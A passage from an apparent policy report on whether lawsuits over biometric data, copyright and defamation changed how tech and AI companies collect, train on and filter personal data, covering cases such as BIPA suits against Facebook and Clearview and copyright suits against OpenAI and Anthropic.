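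SOMI has benefited from this difference. In October 2026 the Amsterdam District Court allowed its Dutch suit against X to proceed to the merits, after checking that SOMI could pay for the case and that its funders did not control it. According to SOMI (2026), the suit covers data breaches, targeted advertising and hate speech. It includes only people living in the Netherlands, but they will be included unless they opt out, so the suit would avoid the low sign-up rate seen in Germany. A Milan court has admitted a representative action over the Facebook leak without deciding whether Meta owes anything, according to Legance's *Privacy class actions against major online platforms gain traction in Italy* (2026).

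The Directive leaves each country to decide how similar claims must be to be heard together, so both approaches may survive. Claims over AI training would be difficult under both. A company that trains on all its users' public posts has done the same thing to everyone, which favours the Amsterdam approach. But one user may have posted holiday photos and another the details of an illness, and the model may have memorised neither or both.

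### Suits over Meta's AI training

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training its AI on the public posts of adult European users on 27 May. It relied on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, and let users object. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, but the court refused on 23 May.

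Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), which welcomes the result, describes the court's reasoning. The judges accepted that Meta needed broad European data and that users' interests did not outweigh its own. They gave Meta credit for an objection form that an average user could use, for six weeks' notice, and for removing details such as phone and credit card numbers from the data. They reasoned that people who had posted sensitive facts about themselves had made those facts public. Where someone else had posted them, the judges compared Meta to a search engine and expected the person described to ask for removal, which is little help to someone who doesn't know the post exists.

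The ruling is a rare example of a court crediting a company for cleaning its training data. But the court made this urgent decision four days before training began, so nobody could yet test what the model would memorise.

SOMI asked the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig for a similar order and lost in August 2025 because it had applied too late. Tar (2025), in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*, reports that the training had probably broken EU privacy law, according to court documents. Meta denies this. The two cases mean that claimants must apply early to get an urgent order, before there is any evidence of what the model reveals.

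SOMI returned to court in February 2026 with a German collective action seeking damages for users whose Facebook and Instagram data Meta used for training. According to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026), the action also challenges the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot. The case is pending, and the Federal Court of Justice's decision on X will probably determine whether the users' claims for non-financial harm can be pursued together.

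The largest threatened lawsuit has not been filed. In May 2025, noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, sent Meta a formal demand to stop training AI on Europeans' data. It argued that an injunction would force Meta to delete any illegally trained system, and the whole model if European data were mixed in with the rest. It also calculated that paying €500 to each of 400 million users would cost €200 billion. In November 2026, noyb's own register of collective actions still listed the AI injunction as "Planned". The only case it listed as filed was against CRIF, a credit-scoring company, and did not concern AI training.

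An injunction could matter more to a developer than damages, since retraining a large model may cost more than paying €100 to everyone who registers for a suit. Claimants in Germany now have a firmer basis for seeking an injunction. In July 2026 the Federal Court of Justice held that courts can't reject a claim for an injunction under German law just because the GDPR governs the matter, according to Albrecht (2026), in *BGH*.

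### The incentive for developers

Suppose a developer has trained on 6 million people's data, and a court would award each claimant €100. The developer sees a 90% chance that people will have to register, in which case it expects to pay €1.4 million, as in the table, and a 10% chance that a court will include everyone automatically, in which case it would pay €600 million. Its expected liability is 0.1 × €600 million + 0.9 × €1.4 million, or about €61 million. Nearly all of this comes from the unlikely outcome, so the developer may save more by spending money on arguing in court that the claims are too individual to be heard together than by spending it on better filtering.

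The record still gives developers some reason to take care. A company that trained on users' posts without notice, or ignored objections, would have a much weaker defence than Meta had in Cologne. But Meta had postponed its training by a year and added safeguards after feedback from regulators, before the consumer association sued, so the suit did not prompt those changes.

The safeguards that helped Meta in Cologne mattered mainly to whether it could lawfully use the data. A developer that tested its model for memorised addresses, or trained it with differential privacy, could argue that it had reduced the risk to users, but no European court has yet had to decide how much weight that argument should get. Claimants in a collective suit have little reason to raise the issue, because evidence that the model memorised only some people's details would make their claims look less alike.

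## Did the right to sue over biometric data change what companies do?

Claimants in Europe have to prove damage, and judges there can't raise an award to make a company more careful. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has neither limit, so it is the best available test of strong private enforcement of privacy law. Texas and Washington passed similar laws, but for years only Illinois let individuals sue.

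### The duties and the price of breaking them

Before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's eye, hand or face, the law requires it to tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a breach can claim a fixed $1,000 if the breach was negligent, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless.

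Few people sued in the first decade. Then a mother sued the amusement park company Six Flags for scanning her 14-year-old son's fingerprint for a season pass without following these rules. Six Flags argued that the scan had not harmed him, but in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) the Illinois Supreme Court held that breaking the rules was enough to sue over. Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, counted 12 suits under the law in federal courts in 2018 and 173 in 2020. The damages were the same as in 2008, but a company that broke the rules was now much more likely to have to pay them.

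Illinois claimants can also avoid the federal standing requirement. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI biometric data privacy suit sent back to state court* describes a group that alleged only "bare statutory violations" so that their case would stay in state court, where they did not have to show any further injury.

A jury applied the fixed sums for the first time in October 2022. It found that the railway company BNSF had taken fingerprints from 45,600 truck drivers without proper consent, and damages of $5,000 each came to $228 million. The judge later set the award aside, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or roughly $1,600 a driver.

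A manager at the restaurant chain White Castle had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan gave rise to a separate claim. White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The judges said courts could award less and suggested that the legislature review the law.

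In August 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery, however often a company repeats the same scan. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the limit to suits already under way. According to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, one claimant's 1,500 fingerprint scans could have been worth $7.5 million and are now worth at most $5,000. They work for a law firm that defends companies and think the ruling may reduce the number of new suits. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect smaller settlements.

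The limit probably removed little useful deterrence, because the thousandth scan of a finger adds little to the risk created by the first. Large groups can still make very large claims. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that the Seventh Circuit rejected Apple's attempt to stop the suit from proceeding as a class action. The case is pending. The $32.5 billion would cover 6.5 million people at $5,000 each.

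### Mostly time clocks

The best figures on who sued come from people with a stake in the subject. Fensom and colleagues, who studied 909 federal cases filed between January 2015 and September 2024, work for Analysis Group, a consultancy that supplies expert evidence in lawsuits. Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, covered state and federal courts up to November 2022. She was an economist at the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group that technology companies fund, and she advises other states not to copy the law. The National Law Review reports a total of more than 1,500 suits since 2018.

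Both studies found that workers brought most of the cases. In Harger's data, 88% were about employers that used fingerprints or similar scans to record working hours. Workers brought only 58% of the suits that Fensom and colleagues studied, probably because most timekeeping cases stay in state courts. Neither count is complete, and Harger found nine suits in state and federal courts combined for 2018, fewer than Fensom and colleagues found in federal courts alone.

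Harger identified eight consumer class settlements totalling just over $900 million. The average claimant received $506 and the average law firm $11.5 million per case, which she presents as evidence that the law mainly benefits lawyers. But a firm represents a whole class, so its share of the money is a fairer measure of how much lawyers benefit. The settlements capped lawyers' fees at 30% on average, and at 20% in the largest case, against Facebook. Workers can receive more than consumers. Aljets (2026), in *$9 million settlement ends Thermoflex BIPA class action lawsuit*, reports payments of about $900 each for people who used a manufacturer's finger scanner.

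An employer can comply without changing much. It can keep the same scanner and database and add a release form to the hiring papers. The law accepts a release that a worker signs as a condition of employment, and since 2024 it has expressly accepted electronic signatures. Workers then know about the scan, but they may lose the job if they refuse it. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that a judge let a class action proceed in June 2026 although some workers might have signed consent forms.

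The duty to publish and follow a destruction schedule goes further, since a fingerprint can't be stolen from a company that has deleted it. Both studies counted suits and payments, which can show that breaking the law became more expensive. Neither measured whether companies deleted more data after 2019, so they can't show that fingerprints became safer.

### Features that companies withheld

Consent forms don't work for systems that scan people who never signed up. For example, a home security camera that recognises faces has to scan every visitor, and its maker cannot ask them first. Harger reports that Google removed the "familiar faces" feature of its Nest cameras for Illinois residents. The table lists this and three other cases in which a company withheld a feature from particular states.

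| Company and date | What it withheld | Where | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Matching of selfies with museum portraits | Illinois and Texas | An Illinois suit over Google Photos; no case yet in Texas |
| Google, by 2023 | Face recognition on Nest cameras | Illinois | Many Illinois suits, including one against Google |
| Meta, May 2022 | Filters and avatars that use augmented reality | Illinois and Texas | Facebook's Illinois settlement; Texas sued Meta in February |
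| Meta, October 2024 | A trial of face recognition against scam adverts | Illinois and Texas | Meta's settlement with Texas in July |

The pattern across states is good evidence that these laws influenced the companies, since bad publicity or a change of strategy would not have been limited to certain states. It is weaker evidence that private suits did, because three of the four changes also covered Texas, where only the attorney general can sue. Google withheld the portrait feature in Texas four years before the state brought its first case. The risk of a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation may have been enough to deter Google, or Google may have found it simpler to treat Texas and Illinois alike.

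Some of these features posed little danger, such as filters that add cat ears or sunglasses to a user's face. Adams reports in *Clearview AI settlement limits company's sale of facial recognition tools* that Meta did not consider these filters face recognition but switched them off anyway. This looks like the excessive caution economists expect when damages are high and the scope of a rule is unclear.

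### Facebook deletes its face templates

Facebook used face recognition to suggest the names of people in users' photographs. Illinois users sued in 2015, and the company agreed to pay $550 million. The judge thought this was too little, and in February 2021 he approved a settlement of $650 million. Facebook also had to turn the feature off for class members and delete their face templates, the numerical descriptions it used to recognise them, unless they gave new consent. That November, Facebook announced that it would shut the system down worldwide and delete the templates of more than a billion people.

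Facebook is the strongest example of a company deleting data after a private suit. The settlement required some of the deletion, so the link is direct for Illinois users. The worldwide shutdown of face recognition is harder to explain. Facebook attributed it to public concern about the technology and a lack of clear rules from regulators. In 2019 it had also agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, nearly eight times the Illinois settlement, under an order that required it to get consent before using face recognition in new ways. Under these combined pressures, Facebook might well have concluded that photo tagging was not worth the trouble. The Illinois suit probably contributed, because it put a dollar figure on the feature that other claimants and states could cite, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

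The change was not permanent either. Meta began testing face recognition again in 2024, for a different purpose, and left out the two states where it had paid the most.

### Clearview keeps collecting

Clearview AI resembles a language model developer more closely than Facebook does, because most of the people in its database never dealt with the company. It copies photographs from public websites, uses AI to turn each face into a set of numbers, and sells a search engine that finds other pictures of the same person. The New York Times exposed it in January 2020, and class actions followed. That May, Clearview said in a court filing reported by BuzzFeed News that it was cancelling the accounts of its private customers.

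The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview the same month on behalf of groups representing survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and others. The ACLU wanted the company to delete the faceprints it had taken from Illinois residents without consent and to stop taking new ones. The case ended in May 2022 with a court order that both sides had agreed to.

The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric* lists the settlement's terms. With narrow exceptions, Clearview may never again give private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States. For five years it may not give access to any public body in Illinois, including the police, and must keep trying to filter out photographs from the state. Illinois residents can ask it to block their faces from search results, but must upload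 a photograph to do so.

The claimants had asked for deletion, but the order does not require Clearview to remove anyone's faceprint from its database. On this point they got something much closer to an output filter. The order's five-year terms expire in May 2027.

The ACLU and Clearview both declared victory. Adams quotes Clearview's statement that it would "make no changes to its current business model" and would pay far less than further litigation would cost. This was partly true, since Clearview had already said it was giving up private customers. But the order turned that reversible decision into a permanent nationwide ban, based on one state's law. It did not slow the collection of photographs. The ACLU put the database at more than three billion faceprints when it sued. Clearview claimed 20 billion images in May 2022, and by March 2025 the National Law Review reported more than 60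 billion.

In the class actions for damages, the claimants' lead lawyer, Jon Loevy, told Fortune (2024) that Clearview did not have "anywhere near the cash" for fair compensation. The parties agreed instead that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at the agreed valuation. The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue over a limited period.

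Under this agreement, the people whose facial images Clearview had collected would profit if the company did well. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that it required people to endorse the activity they had complained of. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia also opposed it, partly because Clearview could keep collecting images. If lawyers took the 39.1% they could ask for and 100 million people shared the rest, the average payment would be about 32 cents.

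A district judge approved the agreement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on 13 July 2026 in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*. An Illinois resident would have received ten shares for every one given to a member of the nationwide class, and nobody had represented the nationwide class when the parties agreed on this split. The judges did not object in principle to payment in equity or to a settlement that let the scraping continue. The case is pending again in the district court.

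The ruling also describes how the claimants came to accept money alone. All eight original class representatives refused the deal. The lead lawyers said that attorneys for those representatives had proposed settling only for an order restricting Clearview, continuing the case until the company went bankrupt, or pursuing its customers. The lead lawyers replaced all eight with four new representatives. The Seventh Circuit thought that Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business model, and that a trial might have used up the company's assets before it paid anything. But the change of representatives moved control of the case from people who wanted to restrict the company to people who would accept a share in the company.

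Litigation may still have hurt Clearview. According to a memo in the case quoted by Biometric Update, the investment and government contracts that the company depended on "had dried up during the litigation". The memo was written to defend a settlement that depended on Clearview being poor, and bad press or fines from European regulators could also have put off investors. If the suits did make it harder for Clearview to raise money, they punished the company but did not make it stop.

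### Texas acts late

The Texas law was in force by 2009, but the attorney general first brought a case under it in February 2022, against Meta. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle biometric claims along with claims about location tracking and private browsing.

These sums are larger than anything claimants have won in Illinois, but Texas has more people. Meta paid Texas about $45 per resident, and Facebook's Illinois settlement came to about $50 per resident. A determined attorney general therefore got about as much per resident as a class action did over the same feature. Much of the Illinois money went to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned, whereas the Texas money went to the state.

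Texas was much slower to act than the Illinois claimants, who had spent six years fighting over Facebook's tagging of photos by face by the time the state sued over the same feature. Their success probably made the Texas case easier to bring. Facebook had announced three months before the Texas suit that it would end the feature, so the $1.4 billion settlement was for past conduct. Google said that its settlement required no new changes to its products. The clearest change that followed the Texas suit was Meta's removal of its filters.

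Washington's 2017 biometric law left enforcement to the attorney general and excluded data generated from photographs, and no enforcement on the scale of Texas's followed. In 2023 Washington passed the My Health My Data Act, which covers biometric data and lets individuals sue. Fensom and colleagues suggest it could set off another wave of class actions. Comparing companies' conduct in Washington before and after the act would be a better test than Illinois and Texas offer, because the right to sue would be the main thing that changed.

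### From faces to text

Fixed damages without proof of loss would remove one of the main obstacles to suing for people whose personal information a chatbot reveals. Under such a rule, the people whose home addresses Grok gave to Futurism's journalists could each have claimed $1,000.

But a biometric scan happens to a known person at a known time. A truck driver remembers putting his finger on BNSF's scanner, and BNSF had to register every driver for the gate to open, so the jury could multiply $5,000 by the number of registered drivers. Someone whose phone number was in a model's training data has no such event to remember, and the developer has no list of the people whose data it used. Even in biometric cases, claimants lose if they can't show who has their data. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the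 dismissal of a suit by phone and tablet users because the users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data.

A duty to get consent would also be harder for a developer to meet than for an employer. An employer can collect signatures from its staff, but a developer that scrapes the web can't ask everyone whose name appears on it. An Illinois-style rule for personal data in text would therefore work more like the rule for home cameras, which led Google to withdraw the feature, than the rule for time clocks, which companies can satisfy with a form. A rich developer might delete data to limit its liability, as Facebook did, while a small company with little to lose might change its customers and continue to collect data, as Clearview did.

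Claimants are already using the Illinois law against a chatbot that processes pictures. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a proposed class action, filed in October 2026 and still pending, which alleges that Grok illegally collects and stores biometric data when users upload photographs of their faces for editing. If the claimants win, the company could comply by adding a consent screen for those users, without changing how Grok answers questions about where a person lives.

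## Have copyright and defamation suits changed how developers train and filter?

Copyright suits come closer to the problem of a model repeating its training data than biometric suits, which concern scans of known people. Some copyright suits allege that a model memorised a text and then output it. Copyright owners also have advantages that victims of a privacy leak lack. A novelist's name is on the cover, and the US Copyright Office keeps a register of works and their owners. If an owner registered in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. An owner can also compare the model's output with the original.

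When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it filed an exhibit of 100 articles that it said GPT-4 had memorised (The New York Times, 2023). For each article, the newspaper gave the model the first part, and the model's continuation contained long passages identical to the rest.

Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed copyright claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs had not linked their works to those models.

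The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule of American law that allows some copying without permission, for example when the new use has a different purpose and does not replace the original. The table shows how five suits have turned out.

| Case | Filed | Result | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concord v. Anthropic (song lyrics) | October 2023 | Partial agreement, January 2025; publishers' amended claims went ahead, October 2025 | Keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and extend them to new models |
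| New York Times v. OpenAI (news) | December 2023 | Pending; no ruling on fair use by 2 November 2026 | Keep users' chats and hand over a sample |
| Raw Story v. OpenAI (news) | February 2024 | Dismissed, November 2024 | Nothing |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (books) | August 2024 | $1.5 billion settlement; final approval July 2026 | Pay, and destroy pirated copies |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (song lyrics) | November 2024 | GEMA won in Munich, November 2025; OpenAI appealed | Stop storing and outputting the lyrics of nine songs |

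### Where the text comes from

The best evidence that liability changed a developer's conduct is Anthropic's move from pirating books to buying them for training data. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. In his June 2025 ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup quoted internal evidence that the company later became "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. It then bought and scanned millions of printed books, which it would probably not have done if it could lawfully have used free copies.

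The authors did not sue until August 2024, so the change came from the general risk of a suit. It was also incomplete, because Anthropic kept the pirated files. Alsup held that training on books and scanning books the company had bought were fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The company's liability therefore depended on how it got the books, not on what its models had memorised. The authors did not claim that Claude had reproduced their work for users.

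Anthropic's settlement covered about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. Statutory damages for the same works would have ranged from about $360 million at the minimum to about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful copying. Anthropic had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, but it did not have to retrain any model, remove any book from a model's weights or change a filter. The settlement released only past claims and gave no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over Claude's outputs.

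OpenAI also moved away from pirated books. OpenAI (2026) told the court in the authors' suit that it had used books from Library Genesis, a pirate site, to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but none of the later models at issue. GPT-3.5 dates from late 2021, before any author had sued the company. OpenAI made its claim about Library Genesis in a brief meant to win the case, and the Authors Guild (2026) has asked the same judge to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating books. OpenAI also concedes in the brief that some, if not all, of the authors' books, or portions of them, exist on the public websites it used for later models, so dropping Library Genesis did not necessarily remove their text from the training data.

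Licences are weaker evidence that lawsuits have changed developers' behaviour. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* reports more than 20 publishing partners, but the company signed its first deals, with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, before the Times sued. A company might also pay for a licence without any legal threat, because it can give a chatbot current articles to retrieve. Publishers have also acted without going to court. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

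### Output filters

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic because Claude gave users song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, that would require Anthropic to keep its existing "guardrails" against reproducing lyrics and stop training new models on the lyrics.

The two sides settled the first part in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). Anthropic agreed to keep the guardrails, to apply them consistently to future models, and not to weaken them materially. If the publishers notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails have failed, it must investigate and either explain how and when it will fix the problem or state plainly that it will not, and the publishers can go back to the judge quickly. The agreement did not settle the dispute over training,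 and in March 2025 the judge refused to order Anthropic to stop the disputed training.

The guardrails were already in place when the parties signed the agreement, so it does not show that the suit led to them. But the agreement made a voluntary measure enforceable and extended it to future models.

The publishers' other claims could strengthen the incentive. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge at first dismissed several of them, partly because the publishers had not shown that any third party had used Claude to copy lyrics. In October 2025 she allowed an amended claim to proceed, which argues that Anthropic profits from users' copying because it earns money each time someone asks for the lyrics and again when Claude supplies them (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). If that claim succeeds, each unfiltered answer will add to the company's liability.

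Besides its pre-training measures, OpenAI describes two defences against "regurgitation", lawyers' term for a model's word-for-word reproduction of a text. It trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also runs a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that quickly checks whether a sequence of text is on a list but occasionally reports a false match. Checking every answer against all the training data would be infeasible, so OpenAI tested which sequences its models were likely to repeat and put those on the list.

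In a heavily redacted brief, the publishers suing OpenAI say it began this work in May 2022, six months before it released ChatGPT, and ran further tests in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times sent a letter objecting to its use of Times articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before the filter was in place, so the filter came later than ChatGPT. Since the work began before the Times complained, OpenAI would probably have built some kind of filter anyway, but the complaint may have affected how soon it did so and whose text went on the list.

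By late 2024 outsiders could see the effect. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), which tested models on Times articles, had to exclude some articles for GPT and Claude models because the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison guesses that the Times suit may also explain why Anthropic tells Claude to quote no more than a short sentence from a page it finds by searching.

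The parties disagree about how well OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says that its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The longest passages either side identified were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts also used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models, some of them not public, to reproduce articles. According to OpenAI, they got partial reproductions of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

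The publishers say the 20 million conversations are not representative, because OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of those they had selected. Their request for sanctions was still undecided in September 2026. A model can also have memorised a great deal of text even if it rarely reproduces it in ordinary chats, as Ahmed and colleagues showed when they extracted most of a novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet despite its safeguards.

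Courts have given developers credit for low rates of reproduction. In Kadrey v. Meta, decided two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria noted that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorised *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs.

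Low rates of verbatim copying also helped OpenAI against Raw Story and AlterNet. They sued under a law against removing authors' names and copyright notices, not for infringement, and said OpenAI had removed these in preparing their articles for training. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit for lack of harm. She refused an injunction because they had not shown a "substantial risk" that ChatGPT would repeat their articles word for word, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI*. She rejected their amended complaint in April 2025. On that reasoning, a filter that makes copying rare can keep a claimant out of federal court. Another judge in the same district let a similar claim by The Intercept go ahead, and it is now part of the combined case against OpenAI.

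That case could affect retrieval as well as training, because the publishers also object to ChatGPT fetching and summarising live pages. In September 2026 all sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial, and the US Justice Department backed OpenAI. If he declines, a trial could follow in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A ruling that agreed would give companies a reason to limit what their chatbots copy from live pages, which are most likely where Grok found home addresses.

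### Training methods and weights

OpenAI's brief lists several pre-training steps that reduce memorisation. The company has removed duplicates from its training data since at least 2019, began catching near-copies with GPT-3, and for later models looked for passages that recur across many pages, such as quotations in book reviews. It also avoids repeating an excerpt until the model has trained on the whole dataset.

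Developers did take these steps, but copyright suits probably did not cause them. The steps began before anyone had sued OpenAI over its training data, and the company described its search for near-copies in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Removing duplicates costs little and can improve the model, so a developer has good reason to do it even if nobody can sue.

The Munich judgment is the only one of the five results that applies to the weights themselves. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT output the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, the regional court held that the lyrics were also present in the models, and that this was itself copying, even though they existed only as parameters. An EU exception lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the judges held that it does not cover text a model has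 memorised. They also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the output.

An output filter would not satisfy such an order, because the lyrics would still be in the model. OpenAI would have to retrain the model, use an unlearning method, withdraw it or pay for a licence. GEMA had offered AI companies a licence before it sued, which suggests that a licensing deal is the most likely outcome. The appeal was still open when Ahmed and colleagues described the case in January 2026, and it is hard to find evidence that OpenAI has changed any model's weights because of the case.

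### Strangers' chats as evidence

Claimants want to see a chatbot's output logs to prove that it copies text. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered temporary chats and the answers that paying developers receive through OpenAI's API, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Millions of people who had nothing to do with the case could no longer have their conversations deleted. The general duty to keep logs ended that September.

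In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant ones instead, but she rejected this, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. By OpenAI's count there were 24 matches, so the publishers received more than 800,000 private conversations for each copied passage.

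Removing personal details caused another dispute. OpenAI used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the result "unusable". In January 2026 the company produced a version with fewer redactions. More redaction protects users better but hides more evidence, and Wen and Li's tests suggest that it may still not protect them fully. OpenAI says that tight controls prevent the Times from copying material unrelated to the case, which reduces the risk to users.

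The publishers, however, say that OpenAI kept deleting conversations in breach of the 2025 order and claimed it could not search its logs when it already had tools to do so. Lawyers for the Times and the Daily News accused the company of lying, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). If the publishers are right, OpenAI already had a less intrusive way to find the evidence.

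A privacy suit would face the same conflict, because the best evidence that a chatbot gave out Fernando's phone number is in its conversations with the strangers who then called him.

### Defamation and the blocked names

People who sue for defamation are more like Fernando than a newspaper is. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The accusation was invented, and the journalist checked it and published nothing. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in the first American defamation ruling on a chatbot. The judge found that ChatGPT's warnings about errors, which cost almost nothing to add, meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless and had suffered no loss.

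Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, got further with Meta. Its chatbot falsely said he took part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck says Meta stopped its chatbot from writing about him after he complained in August 2024, but its voice feature later repeated the accusation. He sued in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, publicly apologised and conceded that the company's fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google over its models' false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. Google moved to dismiss the case the next month, arguing that he had misused developer tools to produce the errors.

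OpenAI seems to have used the same kind of block. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found others:

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped to expose it.
- Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him.
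- Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, had asked OpenAI to erase his data.
- Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, and David Faber had no publicly known dispute with the company.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it unblocked the name. It did not explain why it had blocked the other names, so the link to complaints is an inference from three or four cases. Hood's case is the clearest because Ars Technica reported that OpenAI resolved his complaint by agreeing to filter out the false claims.

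Ars Technica also found that the names did not trigger the block when developers used the same models through OpenAI's API. The block was therefore in the ChatGPT product, and the models could still make the false statements. Adding a name to a blocklist takes OpenAI minutes, far less time than unlearning would, and it is the fix a complainant is most likely to notice.

ChatGPT's block on certain names also affected other people. It excluded anyone else called David Mayer or Brian Hood, and someone could stop the chatbot from processing a web page or picture by hiding a blocked name in it. The block also removed true information about a mayor and two well-known scholars. OpenAI had little legal reason to avoid these effects, because the people who lose information cannot sue.

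### From lyrics to phone numbers

Privacy suits could also change where developers get their data if the law penalised the use of particular sources, because a developer can recognise a leaked database or a people-search site much as it can recognise a pirate library. A leaked database also names the people in it, so a court could count the claimants once discovery showed that the developer had used it. But American law rarely entitles those people to a fixed sum in damages, and without one they would have much less leverage than the authors had over Anthropic. Avoiding these sources also might not keep the data out of training, because a phone number in a broker's file may also be on an ordinary web page, just as parts of the novels were.

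Filters would carry over most easily to personal information, but they would mainly protect people who complain. The notice procedure in Concord would suit Fernando well, since he could report his number and the developer would have to investigate and answer in writing. But he learned of his problem only when strangers rang, whereas the music publishers can test Claude for their own lyrics whenever they like. OpenAI chose what to put on its list by testing which passages its models were likely to repeat. A developer could run similar tests for phone numbers and addresses before anyone complained, but no suit has yet given it much reason to.

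Copyright also encourages developers to filter out copied wording, which isn't enough to stop models from revealing personal facts. Copyright law protects the way something is written but not the facts, and OpenAI defends its models on the ground that they restate facts in new words. A chatbot that rewords a page about someone and includes their address may therefore be safe from a copyright claim and still expose that person.

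The copyright suits are unlikely to lead developers to change training methods or weights in ways that protect privacy. The Munich court's reasoning could support a European claim that a model stores someone's personal data, but that case involved whole lyrics that simple prompts could extract, and most private details appear too rarely in training data to be extracted so easily. Payment can also settle a songwriter's objection to being in the model, since GEMA exists to sell licences, but someone hiding from a violent former partner needs their address removed.

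## Have regulators done better?

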